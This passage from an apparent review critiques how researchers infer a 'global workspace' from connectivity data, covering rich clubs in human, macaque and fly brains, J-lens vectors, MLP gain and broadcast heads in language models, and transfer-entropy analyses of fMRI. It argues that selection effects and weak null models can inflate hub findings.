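Their simulation of damage used a better comparison. They deleted the links between club members, and the network's global efficiency, which is high when paths between regions are short, fell by 18 per cent. Deleting the same total weight of other links reduced it by about 5 per cent at most, even when all of those links connected club members to regions outside the club. So the links inside the club shorten paths more than the members' other links. But the simulation used only the wiring map and included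 no brain activity.

### "Broadcasters" in the fly

Electron microscopy can resolve individual synapses, which shows the direction of each connection. The fly map that Lin and colleagues analysed contains 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections, each with at least five synapses. Directed paths link about 93 per cent of the neurons to one another, in 4.42 steps on average. A candidate workspace needs a route to every receiver, but nearly any neuron in this brain would meet that requirement.

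The fly's rich club consists of the 40,218 neurons with more than 37 connections, about 30 per cent of the neurons in its brain. A group that large is hard to describe as a core. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has a rich club of 11 neurons, or 4 per cent, though Lin and colleagues caution that the difference partly depends on the criteria and on the sizes of the two networks. They also found no equivalent in the fly of the worm's hub neurons, because most pairs of fly neurons have alternative paths between them.

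Within the club, Lin and colleagues classified neurons by their ratio of incoming to outgoing connections. A "broadcaster" has at least five times as many outgoing connections as incoming ones, and an "integrator" has at least five times as many incoming as outgoing. They classified 676 neurons as broadcasters, 638 as integrators and the other 37,093 as "balanced". They call these definitions arbitrary and say only that such neurons may function as broadcasters or integrators of signals.

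The ratio of outputs to inputs can give odd results. A neuron with 10 inputs and 50 outputs counts as a broadcaster, while one with 300 inputs and 1,000 outputs counts as balanced, even though it reaches twenty times as many partners.

Many of the broadcasters are Mi1 and Tm3 cells, which are in the fly's visual system and have key roles in detecting motion. Few broadcasters lie entirely within the central brain. An Mi1 cell may send the same signal to many partners, but sending it around a motion-detection circuit does not make it available to the whole brain. In Baars's terms, these cells look more like parts of a specialised processor than the exchange between processors. Neuroscientists know what Mi1 and Tm3 cells do because they have studied that circuit directly. With a less familiar cell type, they might have accepted the label "broadcaster" without question.

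### Shanahan's connective core

In 2012 Murray Shanahan, who works on artificial intelligence and cognition, made the most explicit argument from dense wiring to a workspace. He proposed that the brain has a "connective core", which is the physical structure that carries out the global workspace. *Graph measures in task-based fMRI* summarizes his hypothesis and treats "connective core" and "rich club" as synonyms.

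The argument starts from the anatomical claim that the brain has specialised modules and a core of a few highly connected, central regions. The evidence for such a core in mammals is good. In *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*, Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012) used the combined results of many tract-tracing studies, in which researchers inject a substance that travels along axons, and found a rich club in the macaque cortex. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* also describes rich clubs in cats and rats.

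Shanahan then argues that the core enables and guides communication between all the other regions. The wiring makes it plausible that the core enables communication, because almost every region has a direct link to it. Guiding communication is a much stronger claim. A crossroads lets traffic pass between four roads, but guiding that traffic takes something like traffic lights, and the human wiring map provides no evidence of an equivalent in the core.

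In the next step, regions work in parallel and compete, and the core coordinates them into temporary coalitions that determine behaviour. Competition requires activity in one region to suppress activity in another. Diffusion imaging doesn't distinguish excitatory from inhibitory connections, so the human rich club isn't evidence for or against this step.

The coalitions are also supposed to form one at a time. Baars and colleagues' objection to anatomical hubs applies here, since the brain has many of them. Shanahan can partly reply by pointing to the rich club, because hubs that are densely linked to one another could act as a single unit. But the same links might let the club hold several coalitions at once, and only recordings or interventions could show which happens.

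The conclusion that the core is the substrate of the workspace needs all of these steps. Anatomy supports the claims that the core exists and has wide reach, which make it a sensible place to look for a workspace.

But even the location is uncertain. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes workspace neurons as especially dense in prefrontal, temporoparietal and cingulate regions. The twelve-member club has no cingulate region but includes the putamen and hippocampus, which aren't on that list. *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks* reports that when researchers identify the core from correlated activity instead of anatomy, part of its membership changes with the task. A fixed set of fibres therefore can't make up the whole of that core.

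### False and missing tracts

A tracing program uses the direction of water diffusion, averaged over small cubes of tissue. In the 2011 human study, these cubes were 2 millimetres on each side, large enough to contain many thousands of axons. Where two bundles cross inside a cube, the program may lose the path and miss a real link, or follow the wrong bundle and record a link between regions that no axon joins. Van den Heuvel and Sporns acknowledge that crossing fibres probably led them to undercount connections. They also note that the number of traced lines falls with distance, because a longer path has more points where the tracing can go wrong, and that larger regions tend to have more lines.

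Keeping only the links found in 75 per cent of participants removes errors that vary from person to person, but not errors caused by two bundles that cross in the same place in everyone.

A few false links can change the type of a hub. Suppose a region has 16 real links, all inside its own module, and the program adds four false ones, two into one other module and one into each of two more. Its participation coefficient rises from 0 to

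$$1 - \frac{16^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2}{20^2} = 0.345$$

which is above the 0.30 cut-off, so a provincial hub has become a connector hub. Missing long-range links would have the opposite effect and make a real connector look provincial. The existence of a rich club is more secure, because the macaque result comes from tracers and doesn't depend on diffusion imaging.

### Choice of nodes and thresholds

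Van den Heuvel and Sporns repeated their analysis with the cortex divided into 1,170 small parcels and again found a rich club, but with different members. For each of the original regions, they divided the number of parcels in the club by the number expected by chance from the region's size. The precuneus (1.39 on the left and 1.78 on the right) and superior frontal cortex (1.15 and 1.60) remained over-represented, but the superior parietal cortex fell to about 1, the ratio expected by chance.

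The pericalcarine cortex, which contains the primary visual cortex, had the highest ratio, 3.82 on both sides. Global workspace theory treats early visual areas as specialised processors, so this region fits poorly at the top of a list of workspace candidates. Changing the nodes therefore changed the list of rich-club members, although the brain still had a rich club. A claim that a particular region belongs to the workspace relies on that list.

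Hubs may also differ between people. Van den Heuvel and Sporns report that membership was highly consistent across their participants, but Kocher, Gleichgerrcht and colleagues (2015), in *Individual variability in the anatomical distribution of nodes*, still considered it unclear whether healthy adults have their hubs in the same places.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. In *Topological organization of connectivity strength in the rat connectome*, a region counted as a hub if it scored in the top third on at least four of five measures, including in-degree, out-degree and participation. Every network has a top third, so this rule can label regions as hubs even when no node stands out.

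*Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes* defines its rich club as six regions with in-degrees of at least 71. In the unweighted network, however, the rich club was statistically significant only for in-degrees between 36 and 56. Weighting the links by strength gave a significant result at in-degrees of up to 75, so the definition has some support, but only from the weighted analysis.

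In the fly, the threshold of five synapses reduced 14.7 million connections to 2.6 million. Lin and colleagues chose it because automatic synapse detection makes errors, and several of their main results hold at other thresholds. But a neuron that made three synapses onto each of a thousand partners would appear in the map with no outputs, so the map would miss almost all of a workspace that worked through many weak connections.

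### Missing direction and sign

Diffusion imaging can't show which way signals travel along a fibre. In the fly data, Lin and colleagues found a rich club of unusually interconnected neurons when they ranked neurons by total degree or by in-degree (how many neurons each one receives from), but not when they ranked them by out-degree (how many each one sends to). Without directions, an investigator would have seen only the club by total degree and could easily have described it as a core for sending signals out.

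The sign of a connection, excitatory or inhibitory, matters just as much. Most of the fly neurons with the very highest degrees release GABA, which is inhibitory in flies. Above about 100 connections, neurons are no longer preferentially linked to one another. The APL neuron, a well-studied example of the fly's highly reciprocal neurons, provides feedback inhibition throughout the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory. A neuron like this connects very widely but probably works more like a volume control than a shared store. The neuronal workspace model relies on long-range excitatory axons, so a list of hubs that ignores sign could rank the wrong cells first.

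Even the fly map is incomplete in this respect. A computer model predicted each neuron's transmitter from the images, with 94 per cent accuracy. The map also omits electrical connections between neurons and signalling by neuropeptides, small molecules that can act beyond a single synapse.

### Null models that are too weak

A hub or rich club is only surprising in comparison with something. The comparison network, or null model, should share the ordinary features of the real network and lack the one under test. If it lacks the ordinary features too, almost any real network will look special. The fly's rich club shrinks as the comparison becomes stricter:

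| Comparison | What it keeps from the fly's brain | Does the rich club stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Links placed at random | Numbers of neurons and connections | Yes, its members are linked 5.4 times as often |
| Same degrees | Also each neuron's numbers of inputs and outputs | Yes, but by only a few per cent |
| Same degrees and regional links | Also the numbers of connections within and between 78 brain regions | No |

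Most of the 5.4-fold difference therefore arises because the members have many connections. The rest disappears once the random networks reproduce how strongly each brain region connects to every other. Lin and colleagues conclude that connections between regions contribute to the rich club. A degree-matched comparison alone would have shown a rich club beyond what the degrees explain, without revealing that regional wiring accounts for the excess. The 2011 human study stopped at that comparison, so we don't know whether the human club would survive the stricter test.

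In *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, Rubinov describes a way to check this for the mouse and the fly. He measures how densely the regions in the real brain's club are connected to each other in a model network. If a model that reproduces only the brain's modules and degrees has an equally dense club, the club is a by-product of those two features, which biologists call a spandrel.

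A workspace could still run on links that arose as a by-product of something else. But the stricter comparison weakens the common argument that such a dense core must have evolved to integrate information. If ordinary regional wiring already produces the density, no special purpose is needed to explain it.

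## Measure connectivity inside a language model

The fly's rich club stopped standing out once the comparison network copied enough of the ordinary wiring. The same problem is harder to see in language models. Researchers have to choose which directions in the residual stream to test as hubs, whereas a neuron exists before anyone measures its connections. If their method of choosing favours well-connected directions, the measurement will find them well connected. To judge the "broadcast hub" result, we first need to know how researchers compute J-lens vectors.

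### From a small nudge to a J-lens vector

A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. If the change is small enough, its effect is close to linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it. Each entry gives the change in one number in a final vector per unit of change in one number at layer $\ell$.

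A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to need. To isolate the general tendency, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

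This gives one square matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers normally stop one layer short of the end because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. The model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final vector into token scores, has one row per token. The rows of the product $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors for layer $\ell$.

A case with two numbers instead of thousands shows what the multiplication does. Let the row of $W_U$ for "spider" be (1, 0), so that only the first number counts at the end, and let

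$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The J-lens vector for "spider" is then (0.5, 2). Adding 0.1 to the first number at layer $\ell$ raises the final score by 0.05, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 0.2. The later layers use the second number to raise the score for "spider", and the J-lens vector includes that effect. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly, so it would have used only the first number.

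*J-Space* (2026), an article posted on Hugging Face, shows the difference in Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked the concept first in layers 22 to 24.

The J-lens is an average and a linear approximation, so it can be wrong about a particular prompt. But every J-lens vector is a readout traced backwards through all the later layers, and that matters most for measuring connectivity.

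### The J-space is not a subspace

The J-space is generally not a linear subspace, although people sometimes loosely describe it as a densely connected subspace of the model. A linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each point, which the J-space generally does not.

Three J-lens vectors in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), illustrate this. If an activation may use only one vector at a time, with a non-negative weight, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not their sum, (1, 1), or the negative of the first, (−1, 0). Without these restrictions, combinations of the three vectors would cover the plane.

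The same holds in a real model, where the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The J-lens vectors can span the whole stream, so only the restriction to a few vectors with non-negative weights separates the J-space from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues typically allow up to 25 vectors. They chose this number by adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of the model's activity until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would have. In the workspace layers, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors.

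Geometrically, the result is a union of cones, one for each permitted choice of vectors. Dehaene and Naccache call it a "sparse subframe" and stress that its directions use the same units as everything else, whereas their theory gives the brain's workspace its own cells.

Researchers can't measure the connectivity of the J-space by projecting the weights onto "its subspace", because that subspace may be the entire residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues instead measure the connectivity of individual J-lens vectors. J-space content usually mixes several of these vectors, and an MLP block is nonlinear, so its response to a mixture may differ from the sum of its responses to the parts.

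### MLP gain

The first measurement asks how strongly the next MLP block responds to a direction. Take a direction $v$ of length 1 at layer $\ell$, feed it to the MLP block at layer $\ell+1$, and measure the length of the output. Then divide by the typical length for random directions $r$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\text{median}_r\, \lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r) \rVert}$$

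Gurnee and colleagues measured the gain of 2,000 J-lens vectors and 2,000 comparison directions, along which single neurons in the preceding MLP layer write their output. The gain of the J-lens vectors was near 1 before the workspace layers, about 10 within them, and lower in the final layers. The gain of the comparison directions stayed near 1 throughout.

The next block responds far more strongly to J-lens vectors than to the output of a typical single neuron. But single neurons are a fairly weak baseline, because a concept in a language model usually involves many neurons, and one neuron's output may be a fragment that later components can't use by itself.

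A better comparison uses other directions that seem meaningful, such as those learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each of the model's activations from only a few of them. The researchers passed each feature through the J-lens to get a score for every token, then sorted the features by the kurtosis of those scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. One feature for numeric limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were "limit" in various forms and languages. A feature for the loop variable in a piece of code had a kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens had nothing to do with loops.

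The researchers divided the features into six bands by kurtosis and took 2,000 from each. The top 1 per cent had the highest gain, and the bottom half had gain close to that of random directions. In the early workspace layers, the top 1 per cent had higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the model's real workspace directions, since it must assign one vector to each token.

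This is stronger evidence than the comparison with single neurons, but content outside the workspace can also have sharp readouts. According to the paper, "motor" features, which become active just before the model outputs a particular word, also have high kurtosis. A band sorted by kurtosis alone can therefore contain both workspace content and motor features.

Gain also measures how strong a response is, but not how widely it spreads. A block's output can be long because thousands of neurons respond or because a few respond very strongly. Gain resembles the total strength of a node's links in a brain network, which doesn't show how many modules those links reach. Gurnee and colleagues add that a direction's gain can depend on what else is in the residual stream, and they treat the measure as a first approximation.

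### Broadcast heads

Each attention head has a matrix, $W_{OV}$, that transforms the content the head moves from one token position to another. Gurnee and colleagues used two scores to look for heads that carry J-lens vectors both strongly and faithfully.

A head's *gain* for a group of directions is the average length of $W_{OV}v$ over the directions $v$ in the group, divided by the same average for random directions. *Label preservation* measures whether a direction still resembles itself after the head transforms it. If the transformed vector for "dog" is more similar to "dog" than to any other vector in the group, the score is 1. If only "wolf" and "cat" are more similar to it than "dog" is, the score is 1/3. The researchers average these scores and compare them with the result for random directions, because a head that copies everything would score high on both.

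They then ranked the heads in the workspace layers on each score and kept each head's worse rank, so a head that came 3rd for gain and 400th for label preservation counted as 400th. The *broadcast heads* for a group of directions are the top 1 per cent on this combined ranking.

Every group of directions gets its own broadcast heads, including the control groups. The controls were single-neuron output directions, SAE features from three bands of kurtosis, and a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. To make the copy, the researchers applied the same random rotation to every vector. This preserved the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so "dog" stayed as close to "wolf", but the vectors no longer pointed in the directions that the model's weights were trained to use.

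The broadcast heads for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those for any control group. They sit mostly in the first half of the workspace layers. The rotated control rules out one alternative explanation, that any set of vectors with the same clusters and near-duplicates would have heads that seem to preserve it.

Butlin and colleagues consider this the right kind of evidence for shared machinery but find it inconclusive. The scores are averages, so the heads might carry only part of the J-space, or all of it with limited fidelity. A head that copied country names perfectly and garbled everything else could still score well. Scores for each type of content would help settle this, as would a count of how many J-lens vectors at least one head copies well.

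### Connections to individual neurons

An appendix by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to measuring spread. For each MLP neuron, the researchers took the input weights, which determine the direction the neuron reads, and found the closest SAE feature among equal samples from the six bands of kurtosis. If kurtosis made no difference, each band would contain the closest feature for about 17 per cent of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the top band contained it for up to 42 per cent and the bottom band for 6 per cent.

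They repeated the test, comparing J-lens vectors with an equal number of neuron directions from an adjacent layer, so chance would give 50 per cent. J-lens vectors were the closest match for about 15 per cent of neurons before the workspace layers and for 60 to 65 per cent within them. The excess within the workspace layers is real, but much smaller than a tenfold gain.

Another analysis selected the neurons that matched each direction more closely than 99.9 per cent of random directions would, then summed their squared similarities to it. J-lens vectors again scored well above the random level, both for neurons that read from the stream and for those that write to it. Connections to reading neurons were strongest in the early workspace layers, and connections to writing neurons were strongest in the later ones.

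Neither analysis counts how many neurons read from a given direction. In the matching test, most of the neurons could match the same few vectors. In the sum of squares, one very close match can contribute as much as many moderate ones. Reporting how many neurons pass the threshold for each J-lens vector would be more informative and closer to a node's degree in a brain network.

The appendix's measure for attention, the variance across heads in how strongly each responds to a direction, has a similar limitation. A high score means that some heads specialise in the direction. A direction that every head read equally strongly would score zero, although it would be the most widely read direction in the model. J-lens vectors scored highly on the weights that carry content and less highly on those that determine where to attend. This supports the existence of heads that specialise in carrying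 these vectors, but there may be few of them.

### The selection objection

More fundamentally, Butlin and colleagues argue that we should expect directions chosen for their effect on the output to have large effects inside the model too, even if each produces them by a different route. The directions' unusual influence might therefore be weak evidence of a workspace, though Butlin and colleagues don't think this makes the J-space findings as a whole trivial.

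In an invented example, a linear block takes a vector of 1,000 numbers, multiplies the first by 10, and leaves the other 999 unchanged. This system has no concepts and no receivers.

Feed the block random directions of length 1. On average, each number accounts for a thousandth of the squared length, so the mean squared length of the output is

$$\frac{100 + 999}{1000} = 1.099,$$

and the root-mean-square gain is $\sqrt{1.099}$, or about 1.05.

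Now choose random readouts at the block's output. A readout is just a direction that someone decides to measure, and these are meaningless. Trace each one back through the block, as the J-lens does, to find the input direction that would increase it most. The answer is the readout itself with its first number multiplied by 10, because changes to that number arrive ten times larger. Sending the traced-back direction forward through the block multiplies its first number by 10 again. The root-mean-square gain is now

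$$\sqrt{\frac{(10{,}000 + 999)/1000}{(100 + 999)/1000}} = \sqrt{\frac{10.999}{1.099}} \approx 3.2.$$

Traced-back readouts thus have about three times the gain of random directions, even though the block broadcasts nothing, because tracing a readout back shifts it towards the directions the block amplifies most. The same happens in every linear block that amplifies some directions more than others. If the amplification factors are $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$, the mean squared gain is $\sum\sigma_i^2/d$ for random directions and $\sum\sigma_i^4/\sum\sigma_i^2$ for traced-back random readouts. The second is larger unless all the factors are equal.

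The effect is larger under Gurnee and colleagues' definition of MLP gain, which counts only what the block adds to the stream. In the example, the block adds nine times the first number and nothing else. With medians over directions of length 1, as in the paper, the traced-back readouts have a gain of about 9.8. This is close to the published figure of 10 only because of the multiplier chosen here. The example shows that selection alone can produce a gain of that size, but it doesn't show how much of Claude's gain comes from selection.

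The problem is quite direct in the real measurement, because the MLP block at layer $\ell+1$ is one of the blocks through which $J_\ell$ traces the readouts back. It affects the neuron analysis too. If neuron $i$ reads along $w_i$ and writes along $o_i$, tracing a readout $u$ back through its MLP block gives

$$u + \sum_i s_i\,(o_i \cdot u)\,w_i,$$

where $s_i$ is how steeply the neuron responds to its input. The traced-back vector literally contains the neurons' input weights, so some similarity between the two is guaranteed. Attention heads are exposed for a different reason. $J_\ell$ includes effects on later positions, and an effect can get there only if an attention head carries it.

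### Which controls would answer the objection

Randomly rotating the J-lens vectors doesn't produce a useful control, because rotation preserves how the vectors relate to one another but destroys the relation to the weights that tracing back created. In the worked example, rotation would turn the traced-back readouts into ordinary directions and lower their gain from 3.2 to about 1.05. Comparing the original vectors with the rotated ones would then show a threefold difference and seem to confirm a broadcast hub that isn't there.

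| Comparison directions | What they share with J-lens vectors | Do they answer the selection objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Length | No |
| Single-neuron outputs | The model writes along them | No |
| Rotated J-lens vectors | Length and angles to one another | No |
| SAE features sorted by kurtosis | The model's activity contains them | Partly |
| Random readouts traced back through $J_\ell$ | The method of selection | Yes |
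| Other directions with an equal total effect | Size of the effect on the output | Yes |

The SAE features are the best of the published controls. An SAE learns its features by rebuilding activations, without tracing back from the output, so such tracing can't explain the top band's higher gain. Kurtosis also ignores the overall size of an effect, since doubling every token's score leaves it unchanged. However, the researchers used the J-lens to sort the features, and features that a later layer amplifies may also tend to have sharp readouts. They also did not match the bands for total effect.

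The results on writing give some further support. The neurons that write into layer $\ell$ line up with J-lens vectors, and the calculation doesn't force them to, because $J_\ell$ describes only what happens after that layer and contains none of their weights. Training might still lead neurons to write along any direction with a large effect, whether or not it belongs to a workspace.

Two further controls would test the objection properly. The first replaces the rows of $W_U$ with random readouts of the same lengths and correlations, multiplies them by the same $J_\ell$, and repeats every measurement. If these random vectors also had a gain of 10, the gain would be common to anything that affects the final layer, whether or not it corresponds to a word. If the real vocabulary scored much higher, selection could not explain the difference.

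The other control is to find directions outside the J-space that change the output as much in total as the J-space directions do, and compare how many neurons and heads respond to each. A broadcast direction should reach more of them for the same total effect. Like the degree-preserving shuffle for nodes in a brain network, this control separates how much influence a direction has from whether that influence is unusually arranged.

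Gurnee and colleagues report neither control in their broadcast-hub section or appendices. The closest is a random baseline with matched covariance, but they use it to show that SAE features have unusually high kurtosis, not to test gain. They also tried versions of the J-lens that count effects only at the same position or only at later ones, but they compared versions by how well each recovered hidden intermediate concepts and by the effect of ablating them. Repeating the search for broadcast heads with the same-position version would show whether the heads still favour J-lens vectors when the method no longer selects for vectors that are carried forward.

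If the measured connectivity fails these controls, the weights are not evidence for the workspace claim, though the claim could still be true. Support for it would then have to come from interventions, such as swaps that test many receivers.

### Strong directions that carry almost no content

Even a direction that passes both controls could be a steady signal, like the one in the dog-and-cat example. Transformers contain signals of roughly this kind. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few values in the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than others while hardly changing with the input. The model's performance collapsed when the researchers set these values to zero, but hardly changed when they replaced them with their average. This suggests that the model depended on the values even though they carried almost no information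 about the text.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) later examined a wider range of models and found that suppressing massive activations doesn't always do serious damage. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations as near-constant representations that persist across layers and act as implicit parameters of the model. It distinguishes them from attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The two often occur at the same tokens, which the paper attributes largely to the design of current transformers.

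Massive activations could distort the average Jacobian, since they occur at a few unusual positions. Gurnee and colleagues left out positions with exceptionally large vectors and the first few tokens of each prompt, and found no meaningful improvement over their standard method. This suggests that these positions don't produce the J-lens readouts, but it doesn't show that every high-gain direction carries changing content.

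The J-space as a whole changes with the input. As Claude read a list of animals followed by colours, animal words filled the J-lens readout until the first colour, when colour words largely replaced them. An individual direction could still be nearly constant, and MLP gain would not reveal this, because it is measured using only the weights and a test vector of length 1. A direction gets the same gain whether the model's activity along it stays between 49.9 and 50.1 or swings between 0 and 50. Anyone reporting a direction's gain should therefore also report how much the model's activity along it varies between inputs.

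## Estimate information flow from recorded activity

Wiring maps and weights describe where signals could go. To find out what a network does with its connections, researchers can record the activity of its parts. In healthy people they can rarely do much more, so many claims about where the brain's workspace lies come from statistics on recordings. Most of these recordings use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect measure of neural activity.

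### Correlation, common drivers and large modules

The usual measure of functional connectivity is the correlation between two regions' signals over time. It has no direction, and a third region, Z, can produce it by sending the same signal to X and Y, each of which adds noise of its own:

$$X = Z + \text{noise}_X \qquad\qquad Y = Z + \text{noise}_Y$$

If Z and the two noises are independent and equally strong, the correlation between X and Y is 0.5. Yet silencing X would not change Y, because Z drives both. Researchers could remove the correlation by subtracting Z's contribution, but only if they had recorded Z.

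Shared signals also distort the number of links. When 40 regions follow one fluctuation, every pair of them correlates, which gives 780 links and a degree of 39 for each region. In a module of six regions, each region has a degree of only 5. A region that correlates with three regions in each of four modules has 12 links, so it ranks below all 40 members of the large module although, unlike them, it connects several modules.

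Buckner, Sepulcre and colleagues (2009), in *Cortical hubs revealed by intrinsic functional connectivity*, mapped hubs by degree in this way. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*, argued that a region's degree in a correlation network largely reflects the size of its module. Several earlier reports had placed hubs in the default mode network, a large set of regions active when people rest or think about themselves. Those hubs may simply have been parts of a large system. *The diverse club* takes this risk into account by analysing anatomical networks as well as correlation networks.

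Power and colleagues looked instead for regions that participate in several subnetworks, and for places where several systems meet within a small volume. The two methods agreed on a scattered set of regions that differed from the earlier hubs. With these methods, regions no longer rank higher because they belong to a large module, but a common driver that reaches several modules could still make an unconnected region look like a connector.

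### Adding a direction

Granger causality uses time to give a correlation a direction. X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y's next value beyond what Y's own past allows. Transfer entropy expresses the same idea in bits:

$$T_{X \to Y} = H(Y_{\text{next}} \mid Y_{\text{past}}) - H(Y_{\text{next}} \mid Y_{\text{past}}, X_{\text{past}})$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit. The first term is the uncertainty about Y's next value given Y's past, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when X's past is also known. For signals with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the two measures are equivalent.

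Suppose X shows a new coin toss every second, and Y copies X one second later. Y's own past doesn't help predict its next value, but X's past predicts it perfectly, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit. The transfer entropy from Y to X is zero.

Transfer entropy can be just as high when there is no link from X to Y. If the coin toss sets Z, X copies Z after one second, and Y copies Z after two, the recordings of X and Y are the same as before, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is still one bit. A common driver with unequal delays therefore makes the node that responds first appear to drive the other. Including Z's past in both terms would reduce the result to zero, but this again requires a recording of Z.

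### Redundant and synergistic information

Neither measure distinguishes two parts that carry copies of the same information from two parts that carry complementary pieces. Partial information decomposition separates the information that two sources, X and Y, give about a target, Z:

$$I(X,Y;Z) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_X + \text{unique}_Y + \text{synergistic}$$

*A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of two eyes to explain redundant, unique and synergistic information. Information that a person still has after closing one eye is redundant, and information that only the closed eye could provide is unique to that eye. Stereoscopic depth is synergistic because it requires both eyes.

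If Z is 0 when two fair coins match and 1 when they differ, the coins' information about Z is purely synergistic. Neither coin alone gives any information about Z, but the two together determine it. Integrated information decomposition extends this scheme to recordings by treating the past of two parts as the sources and their future as the target.

These measures support different parts of a workspace claim:

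| Measure | Connectivity | Causal influence | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Suggests a link, a longer route or a common driver | None established | None established |
| Transfer entropy | Suggests a directed route | Predicts that changing X would change Y | Suggests that X's signal reaches many parts |
| Redundancy | Suggests a link or a common driver | None established | Shows the same information in several parts |
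| Synergy | Suggests an interaction | None established | Bears on integration instead |

Even redundancy falls short of broadcast, because a part can hold a copy of some information without using it.

### A workspace made of receivers

In *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach used transfer entropy to look for the workspace in fMRI recordings of 1,003 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Participants were scanned at rest, and nearly all also performed seven tasks covering emotion, gambling, language, movement, relational reasoning, social cognition and working memory.

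For the main analysis, they divided the brain into 80 regions and estimated the flow between every ordered pair. Each estimate used ten past time points, or about seven seconds of activity. They divided each estimate by the total information that the past activity of the source and target regions carried about the target's next value, so that flows between different pairs could be added.

To rule out chance results, the study compared each pair of regions with 100 versions in which the two recordings were shifted in time. Shifting keeps each signal intact but destroys the alignment between them, so the comparison protects against false directions that arise from a region's noise level or dominant frequency. It doesn't protect against a common driver, because shifting destroys the alignment whether a driver or a real link produced it. The estimate for each pair also leaves out the other 78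 regions.

Outgoing flow was highest in sensory areas and hardly changed between tasks. Incoming flow was highest in areas that combine several kinds of information, and it did change. Deco and colleagues then searched for a "functional rich club" with a score that adds the flow among its members to their total incoming flow and subtracts their total outgoing flow. If $W$ is the flow within the set, $E_{\text{in}}$ the flow from outside and $E_{\text{out}}$ the flow to the outside, the score is

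$$W + (W + E_{\text{in}}) - (W + E_{\text{out}}) = W + E_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{out}}.$$

They defined the global workspace as the regions that belonged to this club at rest and in all seven tasks. The eight regions were the left precuneus, left posterior cingulate, left and right isthmus cingulate, left nucleus accumbens, left putamen, right hippocampus and right amygdala. Only the left precuneus and the right isthmus cingulate also belonged to the anatomical rich club that they computed for the same 80 regions.

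The score falls as a set of regions sends more information to the rest of the brain. If two sets each have an internal flow of 4 and receive 16 from outside, one that sends nothing out scores 20, while one that sends out 16 scores 4. The second set scores lower even though it is the only one that could be broadcasting.

Deco and colleagues intend this, since they describe the core as sending information out only sparsely. A defender could add that a workspace that holds one item at a time may send little information per second, however many regions it reaches. Low outgoing flow would then be compatible with broadcast, but still not evidence of it. The score measures how much information a set gathers, and a workspace is also supposed to broadcast.

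The choice affects which regions are identified. *Driving and Driven Architectures of Directed Small-World Human Brain Functional Networks* ranked regions by their number of outgoing links and found 13 "driving hubs", mostly in the brain's attention network. They included the opercular part of the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides, which is in the lateral prefrontal cortex. None of Deco and colleagues' eight regions is in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

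Timing is another difficulty. Ignition typically takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, but the filtered fMRI signals contained only fluctuations with cycles of 12.5 to 125 seconds. Deco and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied ignition. They compared their results with magnetoencephalography, a much faster method that measures the brain's magnetic fields, in 89 people at rest. Regional totals for incoming and outgoing flow each correlated at about 0.4 between the two methods, which is some reassurance about the broad pattern but far from a close match.

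### What a simulated lesion can establish

Deco and colleagues tested whether the club matters by building a model brain and damaging it. The model represented each of the 80 regions as an oscillator, with initial links taken from diffusion imaging. A program then adjusted the links and other settings to match the model's flows to the recorded ones as closely as possible, reaching a correlation of 0.6.

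Deleting the ten members of the resting-state club reduced this correlation by a median of 0.28. Deleting other regions reduced it by 0.16, even when the researchers chose regions with high incoming flow. The difference appeared only when they deleted at least five regions.

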